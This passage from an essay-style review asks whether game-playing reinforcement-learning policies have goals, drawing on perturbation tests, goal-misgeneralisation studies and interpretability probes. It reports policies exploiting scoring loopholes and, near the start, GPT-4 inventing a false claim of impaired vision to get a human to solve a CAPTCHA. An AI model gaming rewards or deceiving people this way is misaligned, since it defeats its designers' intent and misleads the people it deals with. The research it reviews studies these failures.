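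Dharna and colleagues' better argument for their view is that different methods have found similar loopholes. An evolutionary search produced a six-legged robot that moved upside down without using its feet, and a later experiment with reinforcement learning produced the humanoid that slid on its hips. This repetition suggests that the loopholes come from what the methods share, a strong search for high scores in an environment with gaps, rather than from a quirk of one method. Such a search does not depend on whether its product is an agent.

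Stories also change as people retell them, so the details that suggest a system acted independently most need checking. The confusion over CoastRunners and the two success rates for NetHack are examples. Dharna and colleagues correct another, a popular story about GPT-4, a language model that persuaded a human worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Early press reports suggested that the model had come up with the idea of hiring someone by itself, but researchers had suggested it, supplied the account, and carried out the model's instructions on the web by hand. The model did invent the excuse that it had impaired vision.

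Even an accurate report usually describes only what a policy did. OpenAI wrote that the CoastRunners policy timed its movements to hit the targets just as they reappeared, which sounds like anticipation. A boat that had settled into a circle of the right size would look the same on video. Someone could test for anticipation by changing how quickly the targets reappear and seeing whether the boat adjusts.

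## Experiments that change the game

In a perturbation test, researchers change one feature of a game after training and leave the policy as it is. They could, for example, vary how quickly the targets in CoastRunners reappear. Such tests are useful because anyone who attributes a goal to a policy is also predicting how it will play in new situations. If a Pong policy is trying to get the ball past its opponent, it should keep doing so when the paddles change colour or the opponent plays worse. If it plays much worse instead, the observer was wrong about something, although not necessarily about whether the policy has a goal. The policy may have relied on a detail that nobody thought important, or pursued something that happened to coincide with winning.

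If a change makes a game harder, a policy may do badly just because it isn't good enough, and the same is true of people. Failure is more puzzling when the change makes the game easier, so recent experiments have mostly simplified games.

### Scoring without watching the screen

The Atari 2600 has no source of randomness, and the Arcade Learning Environment was originally just as predictable. Each game always started in the same state, and the same actions always led to the same result. A program could therefore score well by memorising a good sequence of moves.

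*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* describes a program called the Brute that does this deliberately. It records every sequence of actions it has tried and the score that followed. One attempt is enough to learn a sequence's score, because repeating it would give the same result. The Brute then replays the best sequence so far, occasionally taking a random action in case it leads to something better. In Space Invaders it averaged 1,432 points, against 673 for DQN after the same amount of training, and in Asterix it scored 6,909 against 3,501. It did badly in some games, such as Freeway, but in an earlier comparison under different rules, it beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

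*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* recommends "sticky actions" to expose this kind of play. At each step, the console has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. If a memorised sequence changes action 20 times, the chance that every change happens on time is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. With sticky actions, the Brute's average fell to 148 in Space Invaders and 308 in Asterix, not far above what random button-pressing earns. DQN lost little or nothing, scoring 687 and 3,123.

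In its best game of Space Invaders, the Brute would have made the same moves if the aliens had been somewhere else. Someone watching would still have seen a ship that seemed to dodge missiles and aim at aliens, and might have been surprised by how well it did so. The Q*bert policy that triggered a bug from only some starting points may have had a similar weakness. DQN's results rule out a fixed sequence of moves, so it must have been responding to something on the screen, but sticky actions can't show what.

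### Early changes to Breakout

In 2017 Ken Kansky and colleagues trained a network on a version of Breakout, then moved the paddle slightly closer to the bricks or put a wall in front of the bricks. A person would adjust to either change quickly, but the network's scores dropped sharply. John Foley, Emma Tosch, Kaleigh Clary and David Jensen later built Toybox, which recreates a few Atari games in code that researchers can edit to make such changes one at a time.

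Adding a wall makes Breakout harder, so some drop in score is expected. Moving the paddle is a better test because it barely changes the task. A policy that had learned to get the paddle under the ball should still have scored well, but one that had learned which way to move for each familiar arrangement of pixels would not, because moving the paddle changes all of those arrangements.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

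Pong is one of the simplest games in which a policy can appear to have a goal. Two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and each player scores when the other misses. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) discovered by accident that policies can win without attending much to the ball.

Researchers built policies whose decisions people can read. Each policy starts from a list of the objects on the screen, computes relations such as distance and speed, and feeds these into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. For Pong, the tree turned out to depend on the vertical distance between the two paddles. The policy was lining its paddle up with its opponent's and largely ignoring the ball.

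A policy can play by tracking the opponent's paddle instead of the ball because the game's code makes the paddle follow the ball up and down with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues found a correlation above 99% between the opponent's height and the ball's. The ball also flickers, so the paddle may even be the more reliable guide. During training, a policy that tracked the opponent earned as much reward as one that tracked the ball.

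To check this, the team made the opponent invisible. It still played as before, so a player watching the ball could have continued as usual. But scores fell to the level of random play, both for the readable policies and for ordinary networks that learned from the screen image. The team then trained a version without information about the opponent. It played well whether or not the opponent was visible, so information about the ball was enough to win.

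The failure surprised people who thought the policy was trying to return the ball. Anyone who knew the rule "stay level with the other paddle" would have expected both the good play in ordinary Pong and the collapse when the opponent disappears. In this case, describing how the policy works made its behaviour predictable again, while attributing the obvious goal to it did not.

### Making games easier

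After the Pong result, the same group looked for similar weaknesses in other games. Atari's original source code is not public, so they changed the console's memory while the games ran. In Freeway, for example, where a chicken crosses a busy road, ten memory cells hold the cars' colours, and setting them to zero turns every car black. Other changes are harder to work out. Pong stores the opponent's position in two places, and overwriting one of them does nothing because the game immediately restores it.

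In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) released 50 such variations of 16 games. They tested PPO, a widely used learning method that directly adjusts the probability of each action. They trained some policies on the original games and others on the variations, and at least three people played both versions of each game. The table gives average scores for seven of the nine variations they compared.

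| Game and change | PPO, original game | Same policies, changed game | PPO trained on the changed game | People, original game | People, changed game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stops moving after it returns the ball | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Freeway: all cars the same colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
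| Space Invaders: no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |
| Boxing: player can punch with only one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels to avoid | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies or falling coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

The fourth column is a control. In Pong, Ms. Pac-Man and Boxing, policies trained on the changed game did about as well as policies usually do on the original. The changed games were therefore no harder to learn, and the original policies failed because of what they had learned on the original game.

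Donkey Kong and Kangaroo are different, because policies trained on the changed game also scored zero. With the barrels or enemies gone, a player earns points mainly by reaching the end of the level, and PPO never came across that reward in training. Removing the dangers makes the game easier for people, who understand at once that the hero should climb to the top, but it takes away most of the points PPO could learn from. The original policies' zero scores on these two games are therefore little evidence of whether they relied on shortcuts.

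### The 2025 study

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger version of the experiment. They expanded HackAtari to more than 224 variations and tested 32 of them across 17 games. They compared six learning methods: DQN, three methods related to it, PPO, and IMPALA, which used a more complex network than the others. The policies had trained on 200 million frames of the original game and did no further learning. Each then played 30 times per condition, ten for each of three random seeds, with sticky actions so that memorised sequences would not work.

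For 15 of the games, the team also recruited people through an online platform, at least eight per game. The total appears as 128, 134 or 160 in different places in the paper. Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for 15 more while the team recorded scores, and then played one variation for 15 minutes. The table shows typical scores before and after ten of the variations. For the policies, these are averages of the middle half of the scores, which reduces the influence of very good or bad games.

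| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stops moving after it returns the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Breakout: red paddle and ball | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Boxing: player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Freeway: cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite: ice blocks aligned and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
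| Kangaroo: no enemies or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Star Gunner: mountains removed | 59,269 → 50,838 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 | 2,436 → 2,937 |

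Some of these drops in score are hard to reconcile with any favourable description of the policies. PPO's Breakout policy scored 391 points with the usual colours and 4 when the paddle and ball were red. DQN lost almost nine-tenths of its score in Space Invaders after a three-pixel shift that, according to Blüml and colleagues, people often fail to notice. In Freeway, the policies had learned to cross a road full of moving cars, but most could hardly cross when the cars stood still.

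The results are less uniform than the paper's title suggests. IMPALA did slightly better in Freeway when the cars stopped, and lost only three points in Pong, so it depended less on the opponent's paddle than PPO did. On average it still outperformed expert human players in the changed games. In a variation of Star Gunner where the flying enemies stood still, IMPALA's score rose from 166,881 to 878,106 and DQN's from 59,269 to 235,031, but PPO's fell from 29,288 to 4,244. A note defines the "intelligence" in the title narrowly, as the ability to adapt to this kind of simplification.

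### How fair is the comparison with people?

People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man. Blüml and colleagues compare people with policies by a measure that subtracts what random play would earn:

change = [(new score − random score in the changed game) − (old score − random score in the original game)] ÷ |old score − random score in the original game|

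In Pong, random play scores about −20.6 in both versions. PPO's margin over random play fell from 38.6 points to 5.6, a change of −85%. IMPALA's fall of three points counts as −10%, while people's gain of three points counts as +55%, because people started much closer to random play. People still lost heavily in both versions, and after the change PPO lost by about as much as they did. The percentages measure changes in performance, so they don't show who played better.

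This measure can also mislead when the scores for random play are odd. By this measure, IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games. One of the ten appears to be Bowling, although IMPALA's actual score there rose from 45 to 62. The measured fall comes from the random-play scores of 63 and 90 that the study subtracts. The 63 looks like an error, because the study also lists an earlier figure of 23 for random play there.

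The order of play favoured people too. They always played the changed game last, after up to half an hour of practice, and could keep learning during the final 15 minutes, whereas the policies could not. Some of the human improvement may just come from practice. A fairer design would have half the participants play the original game twice, or let the policies keep learning for a while.

These problems weaken the claim that people improve when games become easier. They do much less to explain why a policy loses nearly all of its score when a ball turns red. The comparison with people is hardly necessary for that result, since the relevant standard is the policy's own score in the ordinary game.

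### What kind of failure is it?

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the policies choose the right actions "for the wrong reasons". But they tested several kinds of change, and a low score means something different for each.

Colouring the ball red doesn't change the rules or the scoring. The most natural explanation for the Breakout failure is that the network could no longer pick out the ball. This fits the result of another test, in which a PPO policy whose input marked where the objects were but left out their colours scored 259 in ordinary Breakout and 256 with the red paddle and ball. The learning method and the reward were the same, so the difference came from the policy's input. A person wearing glasses that made the ball invisible would also stop hitting it, but we wouldn't infer from this that they had never been trying to hit it.

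Inputs of this kind do not always prevent failure. The same type of policy's advantage in Pong fell only from 19 to 12 when the opponent became lazy, but it scored zero in Freeway when the cars stopped. The readable policies from the Pong study were the most robust overall, losing about 20% of their performance. Like the others, they usually coped with new colours and had more trouble with new behaviour.

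In Kangaroo, Delfosse and colleagues changed the reward. In the game's documentation, a mother kangaroo is trying to reach the top floor, where monkeys are holding her joey. But the team found that punching monkeys earns more in total than rescuing the joey, so policies tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. Their ordinary policies got high scores without finishing the level. When the team added a reward for getting closer to the joey, its readable policies completed the level every time.

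A Kangaroo policy that scores zero once the monkeys have gone may have lost what it was pursuing. The result refutes the idea that the policy was trying to rescue the joey, but it is equally consistent with the policy trying to punch monkeys and with the policy having no goal.

Suppose an observer considers three hypotheses about the policy equally likely. It aims to rescue the joey, it aims to punch monkeys, or it is a set of reactions with no goal. Suppose also that the chance of scoring zero in a game without monkeys is 5% under the rescue hypothesis and 90% under each of the others. After seeing a score of zero, the observer should give the rescue hypothesis a probability of about 3% and the others about 49% each. The result is strong evidence that the policy doesn't aim to rescue the joey, but it lowers the probability that the policy has some goal only from 67% to 51%.

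### Competent play towards another goal

Sometimes a policy keeps its skills after a change but uses them for something its designers did not intend, which is known as goal misgeneralisation. The standard example is an experiment that Lauro Langosco and colleagues published in 2022, using CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, policies ran past it to the end. Delfosse and colleagues write in the HackAtari paper that the policies had learned to reach the end of the level instead of the coin. It was similarly unclear whether the maze network in TurnTrout's questionnaire had learned to reach the cheese or the top-right corner, because the cheese had always been near that corner.

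Before the change, "it is trying to get the coin" and "it is trying to reach the end" predicted the same behaviour. Training could not distinguish them, because pursuing either goal earned the reward. The behaviour that surprised the researchers showed that the first description was wrong. Unlike in the Pong collapse, the second description still predicted what the policy would do, since the character continued to jump over obstacles and avoid enemies on its way to the end.

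The HackAtari paper describes the Pong policies as another case of goal misgeneralisation, but that is less clear. To count as one, the policies would have to pursue some other goal competently when the opponent changed. That goal may have been to stay level with the opponent. This would still describe the play if the opponent stood still and the policy carefully kept its paddle level with the opponent's, but not if the policy's paddle wandered. Recording the positions of both paddles would show which happened. The score would not, because the policy loses the point either way.

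It is also unclear whether the end of the level is a goal in CoinRun, because a policy made of simple reactions, such as "run right" and "jump when something is in the way", would pass the coin and reach the end too. Researchers could test this by building levels where the character has to turn back to reach the end.

Observers of Go programs had to correct themselves in another way. In 2023 Tony Wang and colleagues reported that they had trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Amateurs could beat their program, but it defeated KataGo by letting KataGo's stones form a ring around one of its own groups and then surrounding the ring. KataGo failed to detect the danger until it was too late. People then learned to win the same way without a computer's help. Later versions of KataGo, trained on such positions, resisted the original attack, but researchers could still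 train new opponents that beat them.

These defeats surprised people who thought KataGo understood Go as a master does, only better, but they are weak evidence against the claim that it plays to win. KataGo searches for moves that it rates as likely to lead to victory. It did so even in the games it lost, but its ratings were badly wrong for one type of position. So a failure can reveal a gap in a system's abilities without showing that it lacks the goal people attribute to it.

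### Newer results

Almost all the evidence from simplified Atari games comes from one research group in Darmstadt and its collaborators. Part of the group published a further test in the paper *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026). They rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch, which lets researchers edit the rules directly instead of overwriting memory. In Kangaroo, for example, researchers can move the ladders or penalise punching. The team trained PPO on 15 of these games and tested it on changed versions. Scores fell in most cases, including when the change made the game easier, and rose in a few.

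This is useful support, because the policies learned some of the same shortcuts in new games that do not share the old software's quirks. It is not independent confirmation, since the work used one learning method and came from the same group. Delfosse and colleagues also warn that some changes alter the objective or the best way to play, which makes a lower score ambiguous. This warning applies to the earlier results too. They recommend reporting such changes separately from those that affect only appearance.

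Other researchers have started to use similar tests. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluates its policies on HackAtari variations of 13 games, with five random seeds instead of three. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests ten networks for each of four learning methods, and repeats the test after every million training steps. Testing more networks matters because two that score equally well in the original game may have learned different shortcuts. Repeated tests could also show when in training a shortcut appears.

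Meanwhile, programs have continued to improve at the original games. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, report the best results so far on ten especially difficult Atari games, among programs that learn from a single stream of play. Their program, Wayfarer, does particularly well in Montezuma's Revenge, where reward is very rare. It learns skills that last for many steps, such as crossing a room, before it knows whether they will earn anything. It does this in three stages, all running at once:

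1. One network learns features of the game that change slowly and that the program's actions can affect.
2. A second network learns pairs of skills, one that raises each feature and one that lowers it.
3. A third network learns from the game's reward when to use a skill and when to choose single actions.

Lintunen and Machado report that skills learned in one part of a game also work in parts the program has not seen. This is closer than replaying a memorised route to what an observer would expect of a system with goals, because the program can use the same skill for a new purpose. But no one disputed the high scores in the original games, and a new room in a familiar game is a milder test than a change in the rules.

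Models that handle both pictures and text can now play Atari games from written instructions, so researchers can test them by changing the stated goal while keeping the game the same. *AtariBench* (2026) reports that in some games a small instruction about survival can change both how a model plays and how much it scores. If a model's play changes to suit a new goal, the model is sensitive to the goal in its instructions, though a person supplied that goal.

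### Does failure count against agency?

Those who think these policies are agents can reply that every agent fails somewhere. The sponge larva that Chai and Railton describe swims towards light, and would presumably swim towards a lamp. In the HackAtari study, people did much worse at Boxing when they could use only one arm, and in the 2025 study their Ms. Pac-Man scores fell by about a third when the maze changed. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the players may have been tired or may have learned safe routes that did not work in the new maze. Relying on a familiar route is what critics say the policies do, yet nobody doubts that the players were trying to win.

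A single failure proves little, as this reply says. But the same reply can be made about any failure, and someone who always makes it no longer predicts anything. Defenders therefore need to say beforehand either which changes to the game the policy should be able to handle, or what narrower goal it has and how that goal will make it act in a new situation.

Kangaroo would be a good game to try this on, since people have already proposed a narrower goal for its policies. The table shows what behaviour three hypotheses predict after changes to the game that can be interpreted without the score.

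| Change to Kangaroo | If the goal is to rescue the joey | If the goal is to punch monkeys | If there are only reactions to familiar scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the joey on the bottom floor, away from the monkeys | Goes to the joey | Goes to the monkeys | Makes its usual moves |
| Move all the monkeys to a higher floor | Climbs towards the joey | Climbs to the monkeys | Makes its usual moves on the bottom floor |
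| Move the monkeys up and the ladders to new places | Finds a ladder and climbs to the joey | Finds a ladder and climbs to the monkeys | Stays below or goes to where a ladder used to be |

The last change is the most informative, because the policy would have to reach a familiar end by a new route. Success would be strong evidence of a goal, but failure would be weaker evidence against one, since the policy might have the goal and not recognise a ladder in an unfamiliar place. Training on many different layouts before the test would make that explanation less plausible. It would also let a policy that only reacts to scenes learn reactions to more of them, so the test layouts would have to differ systematically from the training ones.

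Similar tests could settle whether a Breakout policy aims to break through the wall. Any change to the game has to be visible on the screen, because a policy that has finished training no longer receives the reward and so wouldn't respond to new point values for the bricks. Researchers could put unbreakable bricks where the policy usually digs, and see whether it starts a tunnel somewhere else or keeps hitting the same place. They could also remove the upper rows of bricks, so that a ball behind the wall would have much less to hit, and see whether the policy still digs. Both tests should keep the usual colours, because if the policy couldn't detect a recoloured ball, its behaviour wouldn't show whether it aims to break through.

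## Evidence from inside the trained system

With the tests suggested for Kangaroo and Breakout, researchers would infer a goal from how a policy plays. They can also look inside the network, because they have access to every number in it. If a Breakout policy is trying to break through the wall, part of the network might represent the tunnel, and changing that part should change where the policy sends the ball.

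A network that plays a game from the screen receives the picture as a grid of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from those of the layer before, and the last layer outputs a score for every possible action. List's example of raising an arm to vote suggests that activations would count as an intention if they represented an outcome and the policy would act differently without them. Early studies measured how much each part of the screen affected the policy's choice, which is simpler than finding such activations.

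### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a picture of the game with bright patches over the areas that matter most to the network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps by blurring the screen a little at a time:

1. Run the network on a frame and record its score for each action.
2. Blur a small round patch, so that the network has less information about what is there.
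3. Run the network again and record the new scores.
4. Subtract the new scores from the old ones, square the differences, add them up and halve the total. The result is the saliency of that patch.
5. Repeat this for patches across the whole frame, five pixels apart.

Suppose a Breakout network gives the actions left, right and stay scores of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1. Blurring the ball changes the scores to 1.0, 1.5 and 0.1. Saliency is half the sum of the squared changes, so the ball's saliency is ½ × (1 + 1 + 0) = 1. Blurring an empty corner changes only the first score, to 1.9, which gives a saliency of 0.005. The ball would therefore appear much brighter than the corner on the saliency map.

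The networks in this study also estimated future reward, and Greydanus and colleagues drew a separate map for this estimate. Training uses the estimate to judge how well the policy's moves are turning out, but the estimate plays no part in choosing moves once training is over.

Some of the maps contradicted what Greydanus and colleagues had concluded from watching the games. Their Pong policy won over 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. They had thought the policy lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. But as the ball approached, the map was dark almost everywhere except over the policy's own paddle. They concluded that the policy had learned a precise series of moves that worked because this opponent was completely predictable.

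This does not quite show that the policy ignored the ball. The method blurs only the current frame, and these networks had a memory of earlier ones, so a policy could track the ball without seeing it in the current frame. In a preliminary test, the researchers shrank the numbers in the memory by 1%, and this affected the policy most just before the ball reached the paddle. But they warn that any disturbance might matter most at that point.

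"Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents" (Greydanus et al., 2018) maps which parts of the screen most affect a trained network's choice of action and its estimate of future reward. In Breakout, the researchers expected possible tunnel sites to stand out from early in the game. Instead, the far left of the wall lit up suddenly and stayed bright until the tunnel was finished. They called this entering a "tunneling mode", which sounds like forming an intention. However, the bright region was on the map for estimated reward, while the map for actions came to centre on the ball and paddle as training went on. The network had apparently learned that a gap on the left meant more points were coming, but it could have learned this without choosing its moves in order to make a gap.

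### Could viewers spot the wrong reasons?

Greydanus and colleagues also built policies that they knew were playing for the wrong reasons. They trained networks to copy an expert policy, with a row of "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that showed the expert's most likely move. For a control group of networks, the pixels were random. Both kinds of network scored at least as well as people, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps showed a clear difference, highlighting the hint pixels only for the networks that relied on them.

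The team then showed 31 students videos of one network of each kind playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. The students had to say which network had the more robust strategy.

| What the students saw | Chose the network that used hints | Chose the control network | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 48.4% | 35.5% | 16.1% |
| Video with saliency map | 25.8% | 58.1% | 16.1% |

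After seeing the maps, 18 students gave the right answer, up from 11. About two-thirds had first thought that the network with hints relied mainly on the ball, and the same proportion named the hint pixels afterwards. The study had no group that watched the plain videos twice, so some students might have changed their minds without the maps. The task was also easier than most real cases, because the shortcut was a row of dots that didn't belong in the game. In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle is an equally good shortcut, but a viewer who saw it highlighted might think the policy was sensibly tracking its opponent.

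### Pinball without flippers

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues computed their maps differently. They divided the network's score for an action among the activations that contributed to it, working back layer by layer to the pixels, whose shares add up to the original score. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around it.

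One of their examples is an image classifier that recognised horses partly by a source tag in the corner of some photographs. The map suggested that the classifier was using the tag, and the researchers confirmed this by pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, which the classifier then labelled a horse.

Their Atari Pinball policy scored better than people but never used the flippers. It steered the ball by nudging the table, gently enough to avoid a tilt, which ends the turn. It sent the ball through a pipe on the right exactly four times, which earned an extra ball, and then moved it to the left, where the policy could score indefinitely. While the ball was on the right, the maps highlighted the icons at the bottom of the screen that count the passes. After the fourth pass, they highlighted the left-hand pipe.

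Lapuschkin and colleagues call this "highly strategic". It does show that training produced a high-scoring order of actions. But the network did not have to represent the whole sequence, since the icons were on the screen. It needed only to steer right while the icons were incomplete and left once they were full. Resetting the icons halfway through would test this explanation, but a policy that planned for an extra ball might respond in the same way.

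For Breakout, the team saved a network at 200 stages of its training and measured how much relevance fell on the ball, the paddle and the tunnel, relative to the size of each. If the tunnel covers 1% of the frame and receives 3% of the relevance, for example, its relative relevance is 3. Across six training runs, the ball became important first, then the paddle. The tunnel followed after 40 to 50 stages, and its relative relevance levelled off at around the 80th. This matches the order in which the networks would need to learn about them, since the tunnel is useless to a policy that cannot return the ball.

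After losing a ball late in the game, the same policy sometimes failed to press the button that serves the next one. It kept selecting the move to the right with the paddle already against the wall, so the picture stayed the same and produced the same move again. Without an occasional random action, the game stopped for good. Anyone who thought the policy wanted points would have expected it to press the button, as it had earlier in the game. The researchers attributed the failure to too little practice with a nearly empty screen.

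Lapuschkin and colleagues write that building a tunnel may require planning many steps ahead, but also that the only intelligence involved might be in the design of the training process. Elsewhere they are more confident, and say the maps make it "clearly evident" that the policy "purposely wants to build a tunnel". The maps show that the tunnel region affected the network's output, but they don't establish whether the policy built the tunnel on purpose.

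### Testing the stories

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how often researchers check such interpretations. They searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims based on saliency maps of game-playing policies. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the policy's behaviour, beyond describing what it focused on. Only three came with further experimental evidence, which in one case consisted of more saliency maps.

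Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations that their own maps seemed to support, using Toybox, the editable version of some Atari games. For each one, they changed the game and checked whether the map changed as the explanation predicted.

| Explanation | Change to the game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Breakout policy has learned to aim at tunnels | Moved the bricks, and so the tunnel, sideways | The tunnel's saliency depended on where it was |
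| The policy for Amidar, a maze game, uses the displayed score as a guide | Froze the score, reset it, made it random or made it count down | Play got worse by differing amounts, but the maps hardly changed |
| The Amidar policy watches for nearby enemies | Moved enemies closer or further away | Distance had almost no effect on their saliency |

None of the three held up as an explanation that could be read from the maps, though they failed in different ways. For the enemies, ordinary play showed no consistent link between distance and saliency, so the researchers did not need to edit the game. The Amidar score is less clear. Play got worse when the score display was changed, so the policy was using the display somehow. But the maps looked much the same whether the score was frozen or random, even though random scores harmed play more, so the maps could not have revealed how the policy used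 it.

The Breakout result counts against a general ability to recognise a tunnel and aim for it. The policy may still have learned to send the ball at one particular part of the wall, which would fit the fixed positions in the two earlier studies. The experiment also measured changes in saliency, not where the ball went. Testing whether a policy aims at a tunnel that has moved would require letting it play on and recording where its shots land. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for generating hypotheses but unreliable for confirming them.

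### Moving the cheese

A saliency experiment changes a network's input. Researchers can instead change the network's activations to learn what it does with that input. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, using the mouse and cheese network from TurnTrout's questionnaire. When the cheese was not in the top right corner, where it usually was in training, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for that corner.

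About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid laid out like a coarse map of the maze. The team looked through them and found eleven with high values where the cheese was. This shows that the cheese's location could be read from the network, but not that the network used it.

To test that, they copied the values of these eleven channels from one maze into the network while it was solving another. They then checked the network's most likely move at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. That move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influenced the choice mainly through the cheese's location, with some effect from other features of the maze.

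The team then edited one channel by hand, setting a single activation out of 32,768 to a high value at a place with no cheese. The mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese, but it was hard to steer to squares far from its usual route to the top right. Editing all eleven channels helped only slightly, raising the average from 0.647 to 0.695 on a measure of how directly the mouse went to the chosen square. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

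This is stronger evidence than any saliency map, because the researchers predicted a specific new destination and the mouse went there. A network that had only learned reactions to familiar scenes would not obviously produce that result. The network seems to represent the cheese's location separately from the way to reach it, so changing the represented location also changes the route.

The edited activation could be closer to a belief than a goal. A person who walks towards a plastic cheese has a false belief about where the cheese is, but the same desire as before. Another experiment by Mini and colleagues fits this reading. They recorded how the presence of cheese changed the activations and subtracted that difference while the mouse was running. The mouse became much less likely to go for the cheese, often as if the network could not detect cheese there. Adding the difference instead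 did not make the mouse more likely to go for the cheese.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the situation. Using three distances in the maze, they correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese in 82.4% of cases, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. Attributing goals to the mouse therefore makes it more predictable, but an observer has to attribute two and know roughly when the mouse pursues each.

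### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a character pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each is on a target. The character can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to play it by ordinary reinforcement learning. Unlike MuZero, the network had no built-in model of the game and no procedure for searching ahead. It had a memory and went through its three layers three times before each move. It played so well, and improved so much with extra time, that its designers thought it must be planning.

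Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan in the network's activations. For every square on the board, they trained linear probes to predict the direction, if any, from which the character would next step onto it, and the direction, if any, in which a box would next be pushed off it. The probes' inputs were the 32 activations that each layer kept for that square. A linear probe is a simple classifier that only adds up its inputs with different weights, so it has little capacity to compute the solution itself.

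The probes predicted future moves far better than similar probes that received the board instead of the activations. Their predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the character stand still for the first five steps, the predictions became more accurate, as though the network were improving its plan during the pause.

As in the maze, being able to read the plan did not prove that the network used it. Bush and colleagues therefore built levels with a short route and a long one. Without edits, the policy took the short route. The researchers then added the pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the policy then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they tried adding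 random patterns of similar size.

| Layer edited | Character takes the long way: plan edit | Random edit | Box goes the long way: plan edit | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These levels were simple and made by hand. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the network and tested it on hard levels. Their probe predicted the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Editing a box's planned direction changed what the policy did about half the time. The policy did not follow edits that would obviously have left a box stuck, so the researchers also tried all three alternative directions, and at least one worked 82.5% of the time. If they forced a poor plan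 on the policy and then stopped, it usually made a better one and followed that. People expect a system with a goal to return to its target in this way after being pushed off course.

The policy also surprised the researchers by often walking in circles at the start of a level, although each step carried a 0.1-point penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues explained the circling as a way of gaining time to compute. The decoded plan changed 60% faster while the policy was circling than at other times. When they added a "do nothing" action with a smaller penalty, the policy replaced some of its circling with standing still, and the total time it spent on the two stayed the same. Six extra steps lose 0.6 points, while a hasty push could lose the 10 points for finishing the level. The policy's goal of finishing with few penalties makes sense of the circling only for someone who also knows that the network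 needed time to work out its plan.

The 2024 study was cautious about how the network arrived at a plan. It found no sign that the network compared several complete plans by their expected value, and concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search in that sense. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later worked out much of the mechanism. Certain channels each stand for one direction of movement, and a high value at a square means "a box here will go this way". From there, the network builds a plan as follows:

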